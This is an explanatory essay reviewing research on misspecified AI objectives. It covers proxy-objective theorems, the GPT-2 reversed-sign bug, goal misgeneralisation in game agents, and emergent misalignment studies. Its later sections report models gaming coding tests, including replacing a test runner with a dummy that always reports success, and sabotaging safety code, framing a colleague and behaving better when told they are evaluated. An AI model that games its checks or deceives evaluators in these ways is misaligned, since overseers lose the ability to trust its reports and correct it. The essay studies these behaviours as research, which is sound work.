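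### Which assumptions carry the result

The terabyte figure depends on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is good gives the agent no information about any other, however similar. The agent also can't start with common knowledge, such as that a log full of random characters doesn't describe a working grid. With a threshold of 0.5, *D* reaches one terabyte only if *B* is about one divided by a number with nearly five trillion digits. Safe records could be that rare among all possible strings of data, because nearly all long strings are noise. But a designer wouldn't need terabytes to rule out noise if the agent already knew that noise was bad, as a model trained on ordinary text probably would.

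Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Values are identical within a cluster and independent between clusters, and *a* becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in the best cluster. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for narrow clusters. But a broad one, such as "the grid stays within its safety limits all year", might be attainable in nearly every environment, in which case *a* is close to 1 and the multiplier almost disappears. The size of the multiplier therefore depends heavily on how broadly a system can generalise from what people tell it, which the theorem doesn't establish.

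The result also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what the agent could bring about. This is doubtful because people often want things close to what they already have, and those tend to be attainable. The designer also has to choose the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual feedback could reduce this burden, because the designer could correct the agent and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of.

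### Where ability comes in

Suppose the designers of the grid agent score it on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one change accepted. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they can't list every trick in advance.

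This supports the commenter in the 2015 exchange who argued that a badly broken AI would mostly be harmless, though that claim is partly built into the model. The gap between the two baselines exists only if ignorant behaviour does much less damage than competent pursuit of an arbitrary objective. That is plausible for a newly installed agent whose suggestions people can ignore, but less so for a system that already controls the circuit breakers, where random commands could black out a city.

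Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a designer can supply, some proxy improves on the contemporary value if the agent pursues it gently enough. "Gently" means with a penalty for departing from a random choice among the best uninformed plans. The proof requires that those plans sometimes differ in quality, so that there is something to gain by choosing between them. It shows that a suitable proxy and amount of restraint exist, but not how to find them.

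### Objectives that leave something out

Unlike the information theorem, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines a specific mistake in a proxy, omitting something people value. The paper describes the world as a list of quantities that people always want more of, with limited resources to provide them. The agent's objective includes only some of these quantities. The paper shows that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted quantity will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, so it wouldn't have settled.

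Suppose the wholesaler values punctuality (*A*) and service to remote towns (*B*) equally, so its true value is *A* + *B*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep *A*² + *B*² at or below 100. The assistant's objective includes only punctuality.

| Punctuality | Service to remote towns | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
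| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The company gains at first because it started with too little punctuality, so the assistant's early results look good. After the midpoint, each further gain in punctuality is worth less than what the company gives up for it, and the assistant stops only when the remote towns get nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a content recommendation example, where the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being but can put only two of them in the objective. Whichever two the designer picks, the agent eventually does more harm than good.

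But the company has lost only about 15% of its starting value, which is not a catastrophe. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough.

Suppose the assistant's objective includes punctuality but omits the company's bank balance, which can go far below zero. Punctuality (*A*) and the balance (*B*) can total at most 10, and the harm from a shortage of either doubles with every point lost, so the true value is −2^(−*A*) − 2^(−*B*). This value is about −0.06 when both are 5, about −1,024 when punctuality is 20 and the balance is −10, and about −1 million when they are 30 and −20. If the bank refuses any overdraft beyond −2, the value never falls much below −4.

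Omitting something from an objective can therefore be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how bad things are when the omitted quantity reaches its minimum. An objective that omits politeness will produce rude emails, while one that omits the water supply could kill people if the agent controls enough of the supply.

The assumptions in this model are also strong. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work". The two that matter most here are that the objective must always reward a bit more of whatever it mentions, and that more of anything must always use up resources. Because of the first, a target such as "95% of orders on time" falls outside the theorem, although, by Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument, an agent with a capped goal might still find a use for extra resources.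 The second fails if the assistant can improve punctuality without using more resources, such as by fixing a bug in its route planner, and then the remote towns wouldn't have to lose anything.

Another reviewer objected that no existing system had the general abilities the model assumes, and that engineers test an objective before relying on it. The first objection is dated, since companies now use agents for many different kinds of task. The objection about testing is still reasonable, and it resembles the paper's own suggestion to keep changing the objective.

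In the punctuality example, a manager who can name only one quantity at a time should name whichever is scarcer. The manager asks for punctuality at the start and steps in when both quantities reach 7.1, which is the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version, in which people keep updating the objective to include the quantities that currently give the most value for the resources they use. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their updates. If the agent could waste resources, it might destroy a huge amount of something omitted from the objective for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off at once.

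A reviewer pointed out that choosing the right quantities requires knowing the true values, which is the problem the designer started with. The paper's other remedy is to make the agent hold every omitted quantity constant. The same reviewer noted that if the objective doesn't mention a growing tree, the agent would then have to keep cutting it back to the same height.

### Light and heavy tails

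An objective can cover everything that matters and still score it inaccurately. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the language model's score as it drifts from the text its original version would write, hoping to keep it where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this works.

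They treat the proxy reward as true value plus an error, and the outcome depends on how often the error is enormous. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so plenty of people are ten times richer than average, while height is light-tailed and nobody is ten times taller than average.

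Suppose a language model writes an enormous number of answers, and a developer keeps only those with a proxy reward above some cutoff. The answers' true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the light-tailed case, the proxy's error follows the same curve, independently of true value. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is always at least 1, and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*².

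| Cutoff for proxy reward | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

If the error has a light tail, a score of 10 most likely comes from a very good answer with a moderate error in its favor, because under a bell curve two moderately rare events are more likely than one extremely rare event. A stricter cutoff therefore finds better answers. If the error has a heavy tail, a score of 10 most likely comes from error alone, so a stricter cutoff just selects larger errors. An error of at least 10 happens once in 100 answers, while a true value of at least 5 together with an error of at least 5 happens about once in 87 million.

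A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. In the heavy-tailed case, about one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. If training raises that to one in 100, the average proxy reward goes up by about 20, but the KL divergence, which the penalty is based on, is only about 0.08 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Training could instead raise the frequency of errors above a million from one in a trillion answers to one in 100,000. The average reward would still rise by about 20, but the divergence would drop to about 0.00015 nats. Nearly all the model's answers would be the same as before, so their true quality would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail there are always policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily low divergence.

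The paper's title overstates this result. "Catastrophic" here means that optimising the proxy yields no more true value than leaving the original model alone. The training is wasted, but that isn't a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, or even in the sense Marklund and colleagues use, unless the rare high-scoring outputs also do serious harm.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one built on the small language model Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 pieces of text written by a chat model. The scores mostly fell close to a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. A language model that produced the best example 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for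 a divergence of more than 13 nats. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a minute fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and later or larger reward models may behave differently.

Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the error is also independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. They cite earlier experiments in which optimising too hard against small reward models made true quality fall, which shouldn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but is often far off on middling ones. The highest scores will then go to middling answers that it overrates, and a strict cutoff will bring the average true value back to where it started. The KL penalty can't be the whole reason that this kind of training has worked so far.

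### The near-miss objection

A participant in an online discussion of brain-like AI wasn't convinced that slightly wrong values are dangerous. They argued that most people get along even though each person's values are slightly wrong by everyone else's standards, so an AI whose values were about as close to ours as a neighbour's might be tolerable too.

This objection mainly denies the assumption, in the main theorem of Marklund and colleagues, that the values of different outcomes are independent. If similar outcomes have similar values, a slightly wrong objective should usually lead to a slightly worse outcome. The omitted-goods theorem doesn't apply either, because a slightly wrong objective still gives every good some weight. Suppose the assistant values punctuality twice as much as service to remote towns, when it should value them equally. It will settle on 8.9 for punctuality and 4.5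 for service, for a true value of 13.4, which is only 5% below the best possible. If it omits the towns, the true value is 29% below the best possible.

Other small mistakes do more harm, though. Suppose the assistant has ten crates to divide between two towns, and each town's benefit is the square root of the number it receives. The objective instead gives 1.01 points for each crate sent to the first town and 1 point for each sent to the second. The assistant will send all ten to the first, for a true benefit of 3.2 instead of the 4.5 that an even split would bring. The weights are almost perfect, but the objective treats a town's tenth crate as just as useful as its first. So whether a small error is tolerable depends on which part of the objective is wrong, and roughly correct priorities may not be enough.

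The comparison with people also mixes up values and power. Most people can't impose their priorities on everybody else, because they depend on others and are constrained by rivals, laws and limited time. Rulers with few such constraints have sometimes done enormous harm, though their values may not have been so different from other people's. Neighbours getting along could therefore be evidence that limited ability makes a wrong objective tolerable (Goldilocks' Law), rather than evidence that a nearly right objective is safe in itself.

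Another of the participant's arguments holds up better against this. People mostly want AI for specific jobs, and a system built for such a job doesn't need the whole of human morality. Some human values, like tribal loyalty, would be dangerous to copy. In terms of the omitted-goods model, a system is safer as long as people keep it limited, because it can't affect most of what its objective leaves out.

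### Whether real systems optimise this hard

All of these results describe what happens at or near the limit of optimisation. Marklund and colleagues give their agent full knowledge of its environment and let it pick the best possible plan. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent eventually maximises its objective. Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with high reward exist, but note that the training process determines whether a model ends up with one.

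Developers usually stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues say such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it, and they leave open the conditions under which it would be safe. The deployed system might behave as though it were still pursuing the proxy, or it might have learned a different goal or only a loose collection of habits. The theorems also assume that the system errs in the same direction every time, whereas a real model's errors may vary from one run to the next, which is known as error incoherence.

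The fall in quality under heavy optimisation shows that real training can push hard enough to separate a proxy from what people want, but it doesn't show that the separation would grow into a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues similarly that research on badly specified objectives can establish particular ways of failing but not, by itself, a probability of extinction. Estimating that probability would also require evidence about what the system could reach, whether people could interrupt it and whether they could recover afterwards.

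## Experiments in which the goal is wrong and the ability survives

The theorems do not show whether ordinary training ever produces a skilled system that pursues the wrong goal. Several experiments have produced one, and the best-known case began with a programming mistake.

### A reversed sign in GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. Human raters picked the most positive continuation from each set of four. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 to score well on it. They had told the raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was.

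A high rating doesn't guarantee coherent writing. In a related test without a KL penalty, the model wrote ungrammatical strings that kept repeating words like "easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore included the penalty, which kept the writing coherent.

Then a change to the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the work, describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It suggests a mechanism like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line, which would have let any rater halt the training.

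The following algebra is a reconstruction from those descriptions. Write *r* for the reward model's rating, KL for the drift from the original model's text, and β for the weight on that drift. The intended score is *r* − βKL. If a bug reverses the whole score, it becomes −*r* + βKL, so the model gains points for drifting, and gibberish drifts furthest. If the bug also reverses the penalty, the two reversals cancel for that term and the score becomes −*r* − βKL. The model then loses points for drifting, as intended, but gains points for text that raters dislike.

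With β = 0.1, a value Ziegler and colleagues used in one of their summarisation tasks, the scores for three kinds of text might be:

| Text | *r* | KL | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant | 2 | 5 | **1.5** | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Offensive | −3 | 8 | −3.8 | 3.8 | **2.2** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 200 | −21 | **21** | −19 |

Each row assumes the model writes only that kind of text, and the highest score in each column is in bold. Pleasant text scores highest under the intended score, gibberish scores highest with one reversal, and offensive text scores highest with both reversals.

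Training can push the model very strongly towards the worst text. Ziegler and colleagues note that the ideal solution to the intended problem multiplies each text's original probability by a factor proportional to *e*^(*r*/β). With both signs reversed, the factor becomes *e*^(−*r*/β). At β = 0.1, if one text is rated one point lower than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 22,000. A model trained to this ideal would write almost only the worst-rated text that the original model could plausibly have produced.

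Two sensible precautions made the outcome worse. Because raters had a rule against explicit text, the reward model learned to score it lowest, and the reversed training then pushed the language model toward it. The KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, but here it worked well and kept the offensive text fluent.

So an ordinary software fault can become a goal error. The case doesn't show how often this happens, since researchers have little reason to write up sign errors that only produce gibberish. It also poorly illustrates the argument that testing leaves goal errors behind, because anyone who read a page of the output would have caught this one.

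### Whether a reversed sign could cause a catastrophe

In 2020, participants in an online forum debated whether the same bug could make an advanced AI pursue the exact opposite of human values. The person who raised the question thought this might be worse than extinction. One sceptic replied that nearly everything else about the system would have to be right for this to happen. The sceptic argued that reversing a poor description of human values wouldn't lead a machine to create the worst possible world, and that reversing the goal of an AI trained to write programs would just make it write broken ones.

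Another participant thought the answer depended on how people build the system. They said a system that starts out knowing nothing and trains on a reversed objective will most likely fail to learn at all, which had happened to them many times. They put the chance of such a system killing everybody before anyone noticed at under one in a million. They found the bug more plausible if builders inserted a goal into a system that already understood the world, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. If someone did, the participant thought the difficulty of specifying any goal correctly would be the bigger worry.

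After this argument, another participant lowered their estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000, though they were still worried. The person who had raised the question thought even 1 in 30,000 was far too high for something so bad. The bug had already happened once, at a major AI company, which was one reason for concern. The reply was that an extra hour reading the code would have prevented it, and that it would probably happen again without much effect on the world. All these probabilities were personal guesses.

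The argument about failing to learn is weaker for language models, because they learn most of what they know from text before any reward training begins. GPT-2 did too, so it could still write fluently when its reward was reversed. The argument that people would notice seems stronger to me than any of the numbers, because a model would behave obviously badly for a long time before it could learn to hide it. But that argument depends on somebody checking the model during training, and in OpenAI's case nobody did.

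Brian Tomasik argues more broadly on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI whose values are almost right could cause more suffering than one whose values have nothing to do with ours. A paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to create creatures that can suffer. An AI asked to fill the universe with happy minds, but with a slightly wrong idea of happiness, might fill it with severely depressed ones. The extreme case is an AI with a reversed sign, which minimises what people value and can do so more accurately the better they have described it.

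Tomasik gives an everyday example from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to warn colleagues that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A gibberish reply would have done no harm.

He also does a rough calculation. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. An AI that cares about suffering can remove at most that millionth, whereas one with a reversed sign would create the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, giving the AI this concern raises the expected amount of suffering. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody would catch the reversed AI and nothing could stop it.

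Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and hopes the sign-flip scenario is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could each write the specification to catch human mistakes. He also isn't sure that near misses are worse overall than an indifferent AI, which might simulate suffering creatures when that was useful for something else. As in the dartboard game, he expects the risk of a near miss to peak somewhere between no work on giving AI human values and perfect work, but nobody knows how high the peak is or which side of it current research is on.

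### Coins, mazes and misleading partners

OpenAI's bug put the wrong score into training. In goal misgeneralisation the score is right, but the system learns the wrong goal because two goals earn the same score during training. The classic demonstrations are about four or more years old and mostly used small game-playing agents.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it and carried on skilfully to the end.

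The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. If the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, they called it a capability failure. If it reached the end but missed the coin, they called it goal misgeneralisation. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would bump into it by accident, so that they wouldn't mistake luck for the right goal.

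*CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, shows why that comparison is needed. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging if developers know which feature to vary, but in a complicated task they may not notice a pattern like the coin always being on the right.

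The two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different wrong goals. The "critic", which predicts future reward, learned to value the end wall, while the "actor", which picks moves, learned to move right. Neither learned to value the coin. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

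Two other experiments varied the kind of mistake. In one, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In the other, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

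Langosco and colleagues also devised a calculation to distinguish lost skill from redirected skill in a simple grid. They compared how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how likely it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. An agent that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it is more useful for clarifying the definition than for testing modern systems.

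*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment that produced the two failures separately in one agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it can follow a partner that knows the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner expertly around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could see its own score. It did worse than an agent with no skill, which would usually have scored 0 or 1 by acting at random.

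The same paper shows how much can depend on whether damage is reversible. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned to chop before it learned to hold back, and cleared nearly all the trees. When trees could slowly grow back even after all of them were gone, the agent eventually learned to chop sustainably, but when they couldn't, it wiped them out permanently.

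Language models can make this kind of error too. The researchers showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which it was supposed to ask for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question first.

The researchers caution that they deliberately designed many of these examples, so the examples give little information about how likely the problem is in practice. The sphere-following agent is more informative here because the problem appeared in a system that other people had built for another purpose.

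### Predicting which goal a system will learn

More recently, researchers have tried to predict the errors. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Most agents trained on one goal object and then on another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

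The agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training had taught them how to choose. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object was chosen more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

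Agents trained on one goal object and then on a second were still attracted to features of the first, even when the two objects had nothing in common. If the objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Developers now train large models in several stages, so an early mistake could plausibly outlast later training that rewards something else. But this evidence comes from small agents in 8-by-8 mazes, and I wouldn't put much weight on it for language models.

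Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco's maze chose colour over shape. The experiments used different objects and training, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer couldn't have predicted one from the other. Brown and Young's method, which simulates how a few underlying values change during training, predicts their agents' choices well, but nobody has a comparable method for the goals of a large commercial model.

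*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective. Standard training maximises average reward. Suppose the coin is out of place in one CoinRun level in 1,000, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. The agent still averages 9.99 out of 10, so standard training does little to correct it. "Regret" is the gap between what an agent scored in a level and the most it could have scored. In the level with the misplaced coin, the regret is the full 10 points. Training to minimise the worst regret would therefore concentrate on that level, where the two goals differ.

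The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training gets close to the best average reward, but not when it gets close to the smallest worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, although they didn't always find the ideal solution. These methods also can't help if the two goals require the same behaviour in every training level.

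### Narrow training that spreads

Game-playing agents learn a wrong goal that happens to fit their training. Language models can learn one narrow bad habit and then behave badly in unrelated areas.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

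A model damaged by training might produce alarming sentences just because it is confused. To avoid counting such degenerate output as goal errors, Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. They threw out answers that scored below 50 for coherence, and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

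The filter also changes the denominator. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent, 12 are coherent and misaligned, and 48 are fine. The filtered rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, but only 12% of all the answers were coherent and misaligned. To know how much ability survived, a reader also needs the number of discarded answers.

Anthropic then studied a less artificial route to misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The researchers told a model about loopholes, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. Once the model had learned to cheat on the tests, it also pretended to share its developers'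 aims and cooperated with malicious users. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour, which fits the security-class result.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used open models because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks. The four models had 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the coding tasks had three loopholes, one of which let a program quit and report success before any test had run.

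Most of the models learned to cheat, but they didn't consistently misbehave elsewhere. Among the models that had learned about the loopholes only from documents, the most misaligned one framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of questions like those Betley and colleagues used. Its overall misalignment score was 12.8%. The four published rates average about 19%, so the overall score seems to be an average over six tests, with two that the team had dropped counted as zero. A comparison model trained the same way but with the loopholes closed also became slightly misaligned, so cheating can't explain all of the misalignment.

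Golechha and colleagues also found that the original judges often misclassified lost ability as bad intent. One judge classified garbled text in a model's private notes as strategic reasoning, and another scored a model's statement that it had no goals as misaligned. The team switched to a single stricter judge that marks gibberish, confusion and evasion as aligned. Betley and colleagues instead leave incoherent answers out of the count. In the example with 100 answers, the stricter judge would give a misalignment rate of 12%, and Betley and colleagues' filter would give 20%.

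Another group reported in June 2026 that it had found reward hacking with almost no wider misbehaviour. It trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a much more varied set of coding tasks and didn't tell them about any loopholes beforehand. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But both scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them, as it had before the training. The group also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models that cheating was evil while still rewarding it. The cheating dipped and then recovered, and the models behaved no worse elsewhere.

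OpenAI researchers reported a similar result for one of their own models, which gave no misaligned answers on two of the tests. However, that model had rarely managed to cheat during training, so it had less bad behaviour to generalise from.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How the model learned the bad behaviour | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Betley and colleagues | Imitating insecure code | About 20% on selected questions |
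| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Told about loopholes, then rewarded for using them | Widespread, including 12% in a sabotage test |
| Golechha and colleagues | Much the same, with open models and three loopholes | About 2% to 15% overall in the runs they list, up to 71% on one test |
| The June 2026 group | Found varied loopholes without being told | About 0% to 1% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different questions and judges. Judging errors probably inflate some figures for small models, but they don't explain Anthropic's result, since the original judges worked well on Anthropic's model.

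The advance information about loopholes is a better candidate. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents made two of their four models more misaligned before either had been rewarded for cheating. Anthropic saw no such effect. The documents may connect cheating with bad character, so that a model that later learns to cheat takes on the rest of the character too. But some models that learned about the loopholes only from their instructions also misbehaved more widely, so the documents can't be essential, though the instructions may have made the same connection.

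It is also possible that the June group's models resist this kind of spread, though they aren't immune to it in general, since both became broadly misaligned when the group trained them to imitate bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. Claude, Anthropic's model, may have a more stable character than open models, which would let a change in one area carry over to others, but nobody has tested this directly.

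The effect of varying the loopholes is harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had only memorised three tricks, and that more varied loopholes would produce broader misalignment. The June group used more varied loopholes and found less misalignment. This counts against the suspicion, but the June group also left out the advance information, so we can't tell which difference mattered. An experiment that varied the loopholes and the information separately in the same model would be much more useful than another comparison between laboratories.

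Published results may overstate how often the effect occurs. One commenter on the June report wrote that there had been a number of private attempts to produce it by teaching models to cheat, and that the failed ones went unpublished. But the tests could also miss some misbehaviour. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned model that it was being evaluated, its misbehaviour fell more than when they told it to act ethically. They tested only two models this way and weren't confident in the effect.

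A heavier KL penalty may also make cheating harder to detect. In a very small number of runs, models under a heavier penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the task. The penalty may have kept the reasoning looking normal, just as it kept GPT-2's offensive text fluent.

Cheating appeared far more consistently across these studies than broad misalignment did, and it doesn't require a malicious character. In one of the June group's environments, GPT-OSS couldn't overwrite the tests, so it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. This took real skill. The model had learned to make the tests report success, much as the wholesaler's assistant learned to make late deliveries disappear, but it scored about zero on measures of malice.

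## Measuring whether errors are random or systematic

The agents that ran past the coin and the models that cheated on coding tests went wrong in a consistent direction, often because researchers had set them up to. Those experiments don't show how much of the error in ordinary models is consistent in this way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by asking models the same question many times and checking whether the wrong answers agreed. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The team predicted from its results that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but critics soon objected that the measurements couldn't support this.

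### How the measure works

The method splits a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the team adds up the variances, adds up the errors and divides the first total by the second.

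Suppose the wholesaler's assistant must forecast how many crates a town will need, and the right answer is 100. The table shows three versions of the assistant, each answering four times.

| Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100, 120, 100, 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

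The first two versions are equally inaccurate, but the first always orders too much, while the second version's mistakes cancel out over time.

Most of the team's tasks don't have numerical answers. In the coding tasks, each unit test (a small program that checks one piece of behaviour) scores 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio of variance to error is *p*. Over many equally weighted tests, error incoherence is the chance that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed. Running the model again would usually fix a failure if error incoherence were 0.9, and never if it were 0.

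For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses KL divergence, the quantity that the KL penalty is based on. The formula affects the score considerably. A model that picks evenly at random among four options scores 0.5 on a squared-error version and about 0.93 on the KL version, given the tiny correction that Hägele and colleagues add to probabilities of zero. They found similar trends with every version they tried, so the trends are more trustworthy than any particular score.

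### The models and the tasks

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The research dates from the summer of 2025, so these models are well behind today's best systems.

The tasks included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, each with unit tests. The models also answered safety questionnaires on topics such as being disconnected or having their training objectives changed. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts were three tries with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance. The team also let the commercial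 models state a probability for every option, so that an unsure model didn't have to guess.

Hägele and colleagues then trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of a surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The optimiser produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, and models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned from these to predict the next step from the current position. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, so early mistakes affected later steps. A model would show bias if it reliably headed for the wrong point, and variance if its endpoints scattered around the right one.

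### Longer runs, larger models and averaging

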